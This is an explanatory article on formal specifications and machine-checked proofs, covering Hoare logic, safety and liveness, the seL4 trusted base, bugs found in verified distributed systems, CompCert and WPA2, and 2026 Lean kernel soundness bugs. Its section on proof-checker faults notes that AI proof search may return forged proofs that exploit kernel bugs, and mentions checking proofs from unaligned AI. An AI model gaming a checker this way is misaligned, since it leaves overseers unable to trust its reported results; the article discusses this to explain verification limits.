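# Formal specifications for hard systems, and whether verified safety can be built up from simple problems

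## What is a formal specification, and what does a proof against it establish?

A formal specification describes, in a language with exact meaning, what a system may and may not do. The system can be a computer program, a circuit, a communication protocol or a neural network. Because the description is mathematical, engineers can prove that the system complies with it instead of relying on running the system and watching what it does, and a computer can check the proof. This is called formal verification. The wider field, which also includes writing specifications, is called formal methods. Chip designers use formal methods routinely, and research groups have applied them to systems as complex as compilers and operating system kernels.

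Since the mid-2010s, researchers have asked whether proofs of this kind could show that an AI system is safe. Much of the disagreement is about what such a proof covers and what it leaves out, and programs of a few lines are enough to show both.

### System, environment and property

A verification problem has three inputs. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list them as a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property that the system should have, Φ, which is the formal specification. The claim at issue is that S, running in E, satisfies Φ:

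S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

The two upright bars mean "running together with", and the sign ⊨ means "satisfies". For traffic lights at a crossing, S could be the control program, E the road sensors and the cars that trigger them, and Φ the requirement that the north-south and east-west lights are never green at the same time.

E is a mathematical object, like the other two. Nobody can write down exactly what a real environment will do, so the model usually allows more behaviours than really occur. In a proof about a device driver, the modelled device may answer early, late or in any order, including orders that no real device produces. If Φ holds against all of these behaviours, it holds against the real ones among them. A model that includes every real behaviour, and possibly some unreal ones, is a sound over-approximation. Such a model can cause false alarms, because the verifier may report a failure that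 could only happen in an environment that does not exist. Seshia and colleagues consider these false alarms acceptable for device drivers and similar hardware-facing code, but probably ruinous when verifying a car in city traffic.

The verifier is the tool that checks the claim, and its result can be yes, no, or inconclusive. Some tools also supply a proof with a yes, so that a second tool can check it. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run of the system that ends in a violation of Φ. The result is inconclusive when the tool runs out of time or memory, or gives up. Better engineering can make inconclusive results less common but cannot eliminate them, because no algorithm can settle every question of this form.

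A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim that a system meets its specification. A sound verifier may still fail to answer or reject a correct system. One that rejected every system would be sound but useless.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

For a program that takes an input, computes and stops, the specification is often a pair of conditions. The precondition P describes what must be true before the program C starts, and the postcondition Q describes what must be true when it finishes. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P holds at the start and C finishes, then Q holds at the end. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the idea to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers attach assertions to a program that a checker could confirm separately. Robert Floyd made this a formal method for flowcharts in 1967, and Tony Hoare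 adapted it to program text in 1969.

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, worked through a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over the non-negative integers:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)

The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0. While y is no greater than r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y, which is what "quotient and remainder" means. The precondition is "true", so Hoare required nothing of the input.

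The loop is the hard part of the proof because it may run three times or three billion times. The solution is to find an invariant, a condition that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. With x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes from 0 to 3, and r + 5q is always 17.

Proving this for all inputs takes three checks. First, before the loop, r is x and q is 0, so the invariant is x = x + y × 0, which is true. Second, each pass through the loop must preserve the invariant. Under Hoare's rule for assignments, whatever should be true of a variable after an assignment must already be true of the expression that replaces it. So for x = r + y × q to hold after both assignments, x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q) must hold before them. This simplifies to x = r + y × q, which held by assumption. The subtraction is valid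 because the loop runs only when y ≤ r. Third, when the loop stops, its test has failed, so r < y, which together with the invariant gives the postcondition. This short proof covers every possible input and every possible number of passes by induction over steps. The hard part is usually finding the invariant.

If y is 0, it always fits into r, subtracting it leaves r unchanged, and the program runs forever. Hoare's theorem is still true because it covers the program's results only if the program finishes. Hoare acknowledged that the property his theorem establishes is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program terminates.

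### Safety and liveness

The division proof is missing a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A safety property, in the technical sense, requires that something bad never happens. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates both with traffic lights. The safety property is that the two directions never show green at once, and the liveness property is that a red light eventually turns green. A controller that keeps every light red forever satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property.

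Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can turn into a run in P, so a violation occurs at an identifiable point and can't be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite prefix can be continued into a run in P. They proved that every such property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program terminates with the right answer" splits into the safety property "it never terminates with a wrong answer" and the liveness property "it terminates".

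Each half has its own style of proof, and the one for safety again uses an invariant. Suppose both lights start at red, and the control program turns a light green only while the other is red. The first state does not have two greens. From any state without two greens, a single step either turns a light red, which cannot create a second green, or turns one green while the other is red. So the lights are never both green, however long the crossing operates. A property that concerns a whole history must first be restated as one about single states. For the requirement that a variable x never returns to an earlier value, Wayne, in *safety and liveness*, adds a record of all past values to the model, so that the invariant becomes that x is not in the record.

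A liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever. Turing suggested using such a quantity in 1949 to show that a program stops. In the division program, r is such a quantity. If y is at least 1, r falls by at least 1 on each pass and cannot go below 0, so the loop ends. Proving that Hoare's example stops therefore requires adding only the precondition y > 0 and this short argument.

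The technical meaning of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one and does not depend on harm. For example, "The display never shows the number 7" is a safety property. "The light eventually turns green" is not, because no amount of waiting at a red light proves that it will never change. Engineers often avoid this problem by adding a deadline. "The light turns green within two minutes" is a safety property, since a finite run can violate it.

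### A sorting routine, specified four times

Proofs like these are only as good as the property Φ. The standard classroom example is a routine that sorts a list of numbers. *Interfaces and Specifications* (Pucella, 2009) builds up the specification in stages. The first requires only that the routine take a list of integers and return a list of integers, so a routine that returns its input unchanged satisfies it.

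The second attempt requires the output to be in increasing order, but a program can satisfy this without sorting its input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. So does Pucella's own example, which returns only the first element. A verifier would correctly accept either program.

Evidently the output has to keep the contents of the input. A natural third attempt adds that every element of the input must appear in the output, and every element of the output in the input. But then a program may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Repeated elements have to occur equally often on both sides, and the condition that captures this is that the output is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the input. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proof, has the result in one line. A function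 f is a sorting algorithm if, for every list al,

Permutation al (f al) ∧ sorted (f al)

The empty-list program now fails on any non-empty input. Insertion sort satisfies the specification, and the proof is by induction on the length of the list. Insertion sort sorts everything after the first element and then inserts the first element where it belongs, so the main step is to show that inserting an element into a sorted list leaves it sorted.

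Even "sorted" can be defined in more than one way. The textbook's main definition compares only neighbouring elements. An alternative compares the elements at any two positions i < j, and needs extra clauses for positions beyond the end of the list. The two definitions are equivalent, but proofs from the first are much easier, so the textbook recommends proving the equivalence once and then working with the convenient version.

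The specification still doesn't limit time or memory. A program that tries every rearrangement of its input until it finds one that is in order meets the specification in full, because it always stops and its output is always a sorted permutation. But 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so at a billion a second the program could take 77 years. Software Foundations discusses the time and memory that insertion sort uses but doesn't prove anything about them. Adding a line to Φ would not be enough to include them, because S is a mathematical function from lists to lists here, and a function has no duration. Stating a time limit would require a richer model of the system that assigns a time to each step.

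A complete specification rules out every behaviour its writers would reject. Even for sorting, which people have understood since the first computers, getting close to a complete specification takes four attempts and a change of model.

### What a reader of the proof has to trust

Long proofs by hand contain mistakes, so verification of any size uses a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle in which people write proofs and the machine checks every step. Proof assistants keep the checking code small. According to Lean's language reference, a minimal kernel only checks finished proofs. Lean also has a large set of tactics, which are programs that search for proof steps. A bug in a tactic cannot make Lean accept a false theorem, because the kernel still checks whatever proof the tactic produces. A proof's validity therefore doesn't depend on whether a student, a search program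 or a language model found it.

This leaves the kernel, which might have bugs too. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second, independent checker that runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and can recheck all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The checker is written in Lean itself, which Carneiro used to prove parts of the kernel correct. The Lean reference also describes a procedure for checking proofs from sources that might cheat, such as prize competitions and unaligned AI. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and a tool replays the submitted proof and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The procedure depends on the statement being correct, which the tool does not check.

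A proof's trusted base is everything that the proof does not check but that must be correct for its conclusion to hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes one in unusual detail. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart, and its main proof shows that about 10,000 lines of C code behave as the specification requires. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. It also assumes that the underlying logic is consistent and the prover is correct, though the developers think these two assumptions are much less likely to cause trouble than the rest. They argue that further work could in principle remove the assumptions about code, but that some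 assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

### Which gap a proof closes

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, distinguishes four things: the properties that ought to hold, the specification, the implementation and reality. He says the difficulty of formal methods lies in the gaps between them. The examples above fit the same scheme if we replace the first item with what people want. Someone then writes a specification, someone builds an implementation (a program, a circuit or a neural network), and a physical machine runs it in a physical place.

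A proof closes the middle gap, between the specification and the implementation, for every input and every run that the models of S and E contain. It does not narrow the other two. The specification gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote, and the empty-list program is an example of it. The seL4 developers write that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The gap between the implementation and the machine contains the trusted base and anything in the surroundings that E left out. Hoare recognized both gaps in 1969. His claim for program proofs held only if the user's intentions could be described rigorously, and he expected the remaining confidence to be limited by the reliability of the electronics.

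Testing has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A test runs the real program on a real machine, so it also exercises the compiler and the hardware, and a person who looks at the result may notice that it is not what anyone wanted. But each test covers only one input. Edsger Dijkstra famously remarked that tests can reveal bugs but never show their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on the remark, describes an exception that Dijkstra himself allowed, which is that one can try every input if the set is finite. This is rarely practical. Two 64-bit numbers can form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, so testing addition on all of them at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years, whereas an algebraic proof covers every pair at once.

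The two methods therefore work best together, and seL4's developers still run hundreds of tests on every code change. Some tests check the parts that the proof assumes are correct, such as the handling of memory caches. Others run verified code to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended. The developers report no functional defects in verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, and in their assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

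## Why do formally verified systems still fail?

The seL4 developers found their remaining defects outside the verified code, as did most people who looked for faults in other verified software. In nearly all of these cases the proof was correct, but either the specification was flawed or the proof relied on a false assumption.

The claim S ∥ E ⊨ Φ gives a way to sort the causes of failure. The property Φ may contain a wrong requirement, which constrains something other than what its writer intended, or omit one that users take for granted. The environment model E may contain a false assumption, such as that a network never loses a message. The trusted base may contain a fault, whether in the compiler, the hardware, the proof tools or any code the proof leaves out.

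### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs and found all four causes. A distributed system runs on several servers that exchange messages. In these three, each server keeps a copy of the same data so that the service keeps running if one server crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies in agreement. Such protocols are hard to implement because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and any server can stop at any moment.

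Two of the systems, IronFleet and Verdi, are designed to provide linearizability, which means that a group of servers behaves like a single machine that carries out each command at one definite moment. Chapar, the third, is designed to provide a weaker property, causal consistency, under which anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. IronFleet used Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, while Verdi and Chapar used Rocq, then called Coq.

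The verified programs all access the network and the disk through hand-written interface code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer. The proofs rely on a description of how this code behaves, but they don't verify that the code matches it.

Fonseca and colleagues read the source code, the specifications and the documentation, noted what each system assumed, and turned the assumptions into guesses about possible bugs. They then ran the systems under a tool that makes the network and the disk behave as badly as an operating system allows. It duplicates and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short and returns spurious errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs that other researchers had reported in unverified systems. They searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs:

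| Where the bug lay | Bugs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | One check tested the wrong variable; one expected guarantee was absent |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two tools reported success after a failure; one package contained incompatible files |
| Interface code, communication | 5 | The code mishandled split, lost, duplicated, oversized or malformed messages |
| Interface code, disk | 3 | The code mishandled crashes during writing and errors during reading |
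| Interface code, resource limits | 3 | Long messages or long lists exceeded the available space |

They looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the hardest part of each system and the part the proofs cover, and found none. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang. The proofs of Verdi and Chapar would not have ruled out these failures even if they had covered the interface code. Their developers set out to prove only safety properties, which exclude wrong answers but not a server that stops responding. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no interface bugs.

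### Wrong and missing requirements

The wrong requirement was in a small client program that Chapar's developers had verified along with the server. One client stores a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second client reads the post and, if it finds that word, reads the photo. Under causal consistency the photo must be there, so the program should report a fault if the photo is empty. Instead it reported a fault if the post was empty. The program reached this check only when the post contained "Uploaded", so the check could never fail, and a verifier could pass the program whether or not the photo had arrived. The fix replaced one variable name with another.

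IronFleet's specification did not require the server to recognise duplicate requests. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, and a server that doesn't recognise the second copy may carry out the same command twice. IronFleet's server handled duplicates correctly, but Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that it no longer recognised them, and the verifier still accepted it. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved, in Dafny, that a single command could take the counter to any value.

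IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug. They had known about the omission, did not consider this guarantee part of linearizability, and thought that the application could filter out duplicates. They added a comment to the source code explaining the limit. Fonseca and colleagues count it as a bug because applications generally expect the guarantee from such a library. Both positions are reasonable, but the disagreement is a hazard because a programmer who reads "linearizable" in the broader sense will rely on a guarantee that nobody proved.

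A missing requirement did far more damage in WPA2, the protocol that encrypts traffic on most Wi-Fi networks. Before a phone and a router exchange data, they agree on a fresh key through a four-message handshake. Researchers published proof sketches for the handshake in 2005, and for more than a decade afterward the only serious attack on the protocol was password guessing. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* by Vanhoef and Piessens showed how to break it without guessing the password.

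Their attack exploits how the handshake handles lost messages. After the third message, the phone installs the key, sets a packet counter to zero and confirms with the fourth message. The counter supplies a nonce, a number the phone must use only once with a given key. If the router receives no confirmation, it sends the third message again. An attacker within radio range can therefore block the confirmation, wait until the phone has encrypted some packets, and let the repeated third message through. The phone then reinstalls the key and resets the counter to zero, so it encrypts its next packets with nonces it has already used.

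The encryption works by turning the key and the nonce into a stream of bits k, and combining it with the message m bit by bit, so that the phone transmits c = m ⊕ k (the sign ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree). If two messages share a key and a nonce, they share k, and k cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An attacker who knows or can guess the first message can then compute the second. Much network traffic is predictable enough for this. With one of the encryption schemes that WPA2 permits, the attacker can also forge messages in both directions.

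The attacker never learns the key, so the older result that the handshake keeps the key secret remained true throughout the attack. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a conference talk with the same title as the paper, Vanhoef (2017) noted that researchers had also proved the encryption protocol secure. That kind of encryption is secure only if nonces never repeat, and nobody had required the handshake to ensure this. The missing requirement was that a device must not install the same key twice.

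Informal repairs didn't hold up well. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the IEEE, which maintains the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers found new variants of the attack that bypassed both. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks. The model includes a power-saving mode that looks irrelevant to security but that one of the variants had exploited.

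Cremers and colleagues also had to change a common assumption. Models of this type usually treat encryption as perfect, meaning that nobody can decrypt a message without its key. Under that assumption, the attack can't occur in the model, whatever property one tries to prove. They instead let the attacker exploit repeated nonces, and without countermeasures their model reproduced the attacks. With certain later countermeasures, they proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates its participants. This is good evidence that the repaired design resists the known attacks and many related ones. But the model came after the attacks, which had shown what it needed to include.

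### False assumptions about the surroundings

Most of the 11 interface bugs in the distributed systems came from false assumptions about the network, the disk or the operating system. The published algorithms behind Chapar assume a reliable network, but Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, a basic internet protocol that may lose or duplicate packets. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a short test. One client writes "NA" under a name and then overwrites it with "Request". A second client reads "Request" and writes "Reply" somewhere else. If the network then delivers the first update again, the server applies it again, and a third client can read "Reply" next to "NA". This violates causal consistency because the third client sees the reply without the request that caused it.

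Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds as long as the network has the properties their model assumes. This is correct, but the program ran on a network that did not have all of those properties, so the guarantee did not apply.

Verdi is meant to survive crashes, but its interface code contained similarly serious mistakes in handling disks. A Verdi server saved a snapshot of its data every thousand events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed the data. In another case, a restarting server got a temporary error, such as "too many open files", when opening its snapshot, and proceeded as if no snapshot existed. It then answered clients as if the earlier commands had never happened.

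One Verdi bug is harder to classify. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory while listing the missing entries, and crashed. The function that built the list was generated from verified code, but its proof, like the one for insertion sort, did not cover memory use. The function would have returned the right list on a machine with unlimited memory. Fonseca and colleagues classify this as an interface bug because the verified code required more stack memory than the machine provided.

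Models of hardware can be incomplete too. CompCert is a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into processor instructions. Its developers proved that most of its stages preserve the program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each designed to have only one possible meaning under the language standard. A test compiles the same program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

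Two of the bugs found in CompCert came from its formal model of the PowerPC processor. For a program that needed a large amount of stack memory, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit into the 16 bits that the processor reserves for it. The model did not limit the width of this number because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject numbers that were too large. It did, so this gap in the model never led to a wrong program, but the proof still covered code that the processor could not run.

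### Code and tools outside the proof

CompCert's other wrong translations came from its front end, an unverified part that reads the source text and prepares it for the verified stages. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to the result of a logical operation, which in C is always 0 or 1. The compiled program should have returned 1, for "true", but it returned 0 because the front end had mishandled C's rules for comparing signed and unsigned numbers. The later stages worked as proved, but the program they received was already wrong. Yang and colleagues found five more bugs like this one.

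The proof tools can have ordinary bugs too. IronFleet's developers used a program called NuBuild to run the verifier on each file and read its output. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier first printed its usual summary, which showed no errors, and then a message about the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so it would report any program as verified, even one with a plainly false specification, and go on to build it. Fonseca and colleagues noticed this because incompatible library files made the prover in IronFleet's download crash every time. Because of a separate bug, users who interrupted the verifier on Linux or macOS saw a message that the files had passed.

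Both bugs were in code that started the prover or interpreted its output, and neither involved faulty reasoning. A very simple way to expose such bugs is to give the tool something false and check whether it rejects it. Fonseca and colleagues recommend running such tests routinely, on the machine that does the real verification.

A recent case shows the same pattern in software that AI systems wrote and proved. lean-zip is a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and ten AI agents built it in Lean together with its proofs. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes one of the main theorems. For every sequence of bytes d shorter than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and every compression level l,

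decompress(compress(d, l)) = d

The theorem guarantees that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, but it does not cover files made by another program or an attacker.

In April 2026 the post's author gave the code to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, along with standard tools for finding memory faults. He had removed the theorems and documentation in case evidence that the code was flawless made Claude stop searching early. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which are programs that run software on huge numbers of mutated inputs and check for crashes. They completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours and found no memory fault in the verified code.

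They did find a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archives. A ZIP file contains a central directory that gives the size of each entry, and the archive reader used that size without checking it. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program request more memory than any computer has. No theorem covered the archive reader. The blog post describes the code under test as purely verified before explaining, further down, that this part had never been verified, which suggests that even someone testing verified code can lose track of what the proof covers.

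The fuzzing also exposed a bug in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To reserve memory for an array, the runtime adds a few bytes to the requested size. If the request is enormous, the sum exceeds the largest number the machine can represent and wraps around to a small one. The runtime then reserves a tiny block, and the program may write past its end. Because the runtime is in the trusted base of every compiled Lean program, this bug could affect many more programs than the one in the archive reader.

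It is less clear how much the proofs contributed to the clean result. The theorem is about getting the original data back, while the fuzzers tested for crashes and misuse of memory. Lean's type system rules out many memory faults in any program, even without a proof. The 105.8 million runs therefore support the claim that Lean programs are robust at least as much as the claim that this one is correct.

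### Faults in the proof checker

In all the cases described so far, the proof checker worked correctly. But in the summer of 2026, several people showed that bugs in Lean's kernel could make it accept false theorems.

Patrick Hulin found one such fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the fault to make the kernel accept any statement. Such a program already had cruder ways to cheat, so the fault added little danger. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for replaying proofs from untrusted sources.

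A more serious fault came to light within days. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar produced the "disproof" with AI assistance, and it relied on a bug in how the kernel handles certain definitions of data types. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the Lean team pushed a fix an hour after his report. A contradiction implies every statement, so anyone who knew of the bug could forge a proof of any theorem. This time a forged proof could also get past comparator, as Lean (2026) acknowledged in the release notes.

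The discovery casts more doubt on proofs that a company receives from a supplier than on those of an honest mathematician. The known exploits required a deliberately malicious program, which an honest mathematician is unlikely to write by accident. In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) points out that the highest level of an international standard for certifying security products requires formal proof. He argues that if a developer had used Lean to meet it, the evidence would lose its standing until someone rechecked the proofs with a repaired kernel. He adds that a forged proof could arrive inside a software package that a project depends on.

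Proofs found by AI systems fall somewhere between these two. A search program that stops whenever the kernel accepts its output doesn't distinguish real proofs from forged ones, so it may return a forgery if that is easier to find. Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, as saying "This is going to keep happening", because AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs. The principle that a proof is valid whoever found it still holds if the kernel is correct, but if the kernel is faulty, it matters how hard the source was trying to get something accepted.

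Independent checkers such as Lean4Lean are the main defence. Carneiro, who wrote it, argues that ordinary testing is poorly suited to this kind of fault, because such faults are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought anything could go wrong, so nobody wrote a test. A second developer will probably overlook different things. Trying to prove a checker correct can also help, and Carneiro reports that his verification work has already led to one such fault being found and fixed.

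In the July case, an independent checker called nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but it had a different one that its maintainer had only just fixed, and Kumar had built a proof that exploited both. Brossard rightly concludes that rechecking with a second program was not enough here. It still made forgery much harder, because the forger needed a separate fault in each checker and a single proof that triggered both. In the notes to version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, Lean (2026) listed another fault that could get a false theorem past comparator, and advised that also running an outside checker such as nanoda would close this route. The same release added several checks to the kernel as a precaution.

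The security company Trail of Bits found another fault in Lean that looks similar but has a different cause. In its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a few lines of Lean appear to prove a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years. The kernel was not at fault. Lean lets a proof settle a question by running compiled code, which is faster than reasoning through every step. For one function that cuts pieces out of text, the compiled code gave a different result from the mathematical definition on extreme inputs. Together, the two results yield a contradiction.

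A user who chooses this shortcut adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean records each such step as an extra axiom, which users can see by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. The list for the supposed proof of Fermat's theorem included one. Trail of Bits therefore recommends following Lean's guidance for checking outside proofs and calls for more independent checkers. The Lean developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

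### How rarely the verified parts failed

The failure to find bugs in the verified parts of these systems is meaningful evidence because the searches were well aimed. Csmith's developers designed it to test the middle stages of a compiler, where the program is rearranged to run faster. They found bugs in those stages in every compiler they tested except CompCert, and more than 325 bugs of all kinds in three years. CompCert's middle stages are verified, and about six years of processor time revealed no wrong translations in them. Yang and colleagues took this as a strong argument for developing compilers within a proof framework. The result does not extend to features that Csmith could not generate at the time, such as floating-point numbers.

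Fonseca and colleagues studied a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems, all more mature than the verified prototypes. Of 555 confirmed bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They attribute the difference between verified and unverified systems to the redundancy that a proof adds. One mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary code, but a programmer's mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. Two mistakes will seldom match by chance, but they may well match when the same person misunderstands what the system is for and writes both the code and the specification.

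The same figures also show the limits of what the proofs achieved. Protocol bugs made up about 2 per cent of the 555 bugs. Far more were in data storage (230) and management tools (160), which the verified prototypes mostly lacked. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the verified and unverified totals directly, since large teams built the unverified systems and many people use them. The count also doesn't measure how much harm each bug did. Still, the figures suggest that a proof can remove the most difficult class of error from a system without removing most of the ordinary ones.

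All 16 bugs found in the three verified systems were in specifications, interface code and auxiliary tools, which the proofs assumed to be correct. These parts typically ran to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for just these parts, and the tests automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers can also extend the proof to cover more of the system. After the Csmith results, CompCert's main developer brought C's rules for converting between integer types into the verified part of the compiler, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer make the development version produce wrong code.

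## How can anyone tell whether a specification is complete?

Developers can bring unverified interface code into a proof by writing a specification for it, but they have nothing formal to prove the specification itself against. The people who wrote it may never have thought about most of the behaviours it should exclude. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. Both readings can be specified exactly, and no theorem can decide between them because only the user knows which one is right.

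Engineers can compare the specification with another record of what people want, such as a set of tests, a reference program or a reviewer's judgement. Each of these is partial and may contain mistakes. If the specification and the other record disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may contain the same mistake.

### Too strong and too weak

For a program that takes an input x and returns an output y, a specification is a relation Φ(x, y) that holds for the pairs it allows. Let I(x, y) hold for the pairs that users would accept. Nobody can write I down in full, but it helps to define the two possible errors:

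- Φ is too strong if it rejects a correct output, so that I(x, y) holds for some pair and Φ(x, y) does not.
- Φ is too weak if it accepts a wrong output, so that Φ(x, y) holds for some pair and I(x, y) does not.

A specification can be too weak for some input-output pairs and too strong for others. The sorting specification that the empty-list program satisfied was too weak. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues show in *IronSpec* how a repair can make it too strong. If the output must be sorted and equal to the input, no program can meet the specification on an unsorted list.

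Since I is not available, people estimate the errors from a finite list of labelled examples. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute three fractions: the share of correct pairs that the postcondition accepts, the share of wrong pairs that it rejects, and the share of required inputs that the precondition accepts. They tried these measures on the small task of returning any integer greater than x, with test inputs −1, 0 and 1. For each input, x + 1 and x + 2 are correct outputs, and x and x − 1 are wrong.

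| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| none | y ≥ x | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| none | y = x + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| x > 0 | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| false | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. A postcondition that is too strong often makes the proof fail, and the developer then wastes time looking for a bug in correct code. It can also be harmless, since a program that returns x + 1 meets the third specification and still does what its users need. A postcondition that is too weak or a precondition that is too strong is harder to notice, because the proof succeeds. In the last row, the precondition admits no input at all, so every program meets the specification, and both scores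 for outputs are still perfect.

### Known cases

Tests can check a specification as well as a program. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) replaced the body of each program with a test's input and expected output, then used Dafny's verifier to try to prove that the specification holds for that pair. This works before anyone has written the program, and it works for many specifications that contain "for all" or "there exists", which a computer can't simply execute. To measure how weak a specification was, he corrupted each expected output in up to five ways and counted how many of the corrupted outputs failed to verify.

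One of his examples is a specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two arrays share. It requires every element of the result to appear in both arrays, and forbids repeats. Human reviewers had labelled it strong. For the arrays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, it accepts the correct answer 4, 5, but it also accepts 4 alone, 5 alone and an empty list, because it never requires the result to include all the shared elements. The specification scored 0.6. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in one clause fixes it.

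Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly matched the human labels. It found at least two more specifications that reviewers had wrongly labelled strong. In at least three other cases, the specification failed a test because the test itself was wrong, for example because someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

This check can only find errors that some test triggers. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports an experiment with randomly generated tests on 189 machine-written specifications. An AI judge had missed seven faulty ones, and the tests caught two of them. Three of the other five were too strong in unusual cases, for example because a limit on the input was also applied to the output. The tests missed these three because every generated test happened to stay within the limits.

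A developer can go beyond single cases by proving small theorems about the specification. Goldweber and colleagues use the sorting example again. The developer claims that the specification rejects the output 42, 500 for the input 42, 1, 500. If the verifier can't prove this, the developer tries the opposite claim, that the specification accepts the output. For the weak specification, this second proof succeeds and gives the developer a definite counterexample. If neither proof succeeds, the verifier may just need more help. The method takes little effort, but the developer has to think of the suspicious case first.

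### Deliberate faults

Mutation testing automatically finds possible gaps in a specification. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that inserts small faults into a verified program and runs the verifier on each altered version, called a mutant. If a mutant still verifies, the specification may be too weak to exclude the fault. Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand when they changed seven lines of IronFleet, and the verifier accepted the result.

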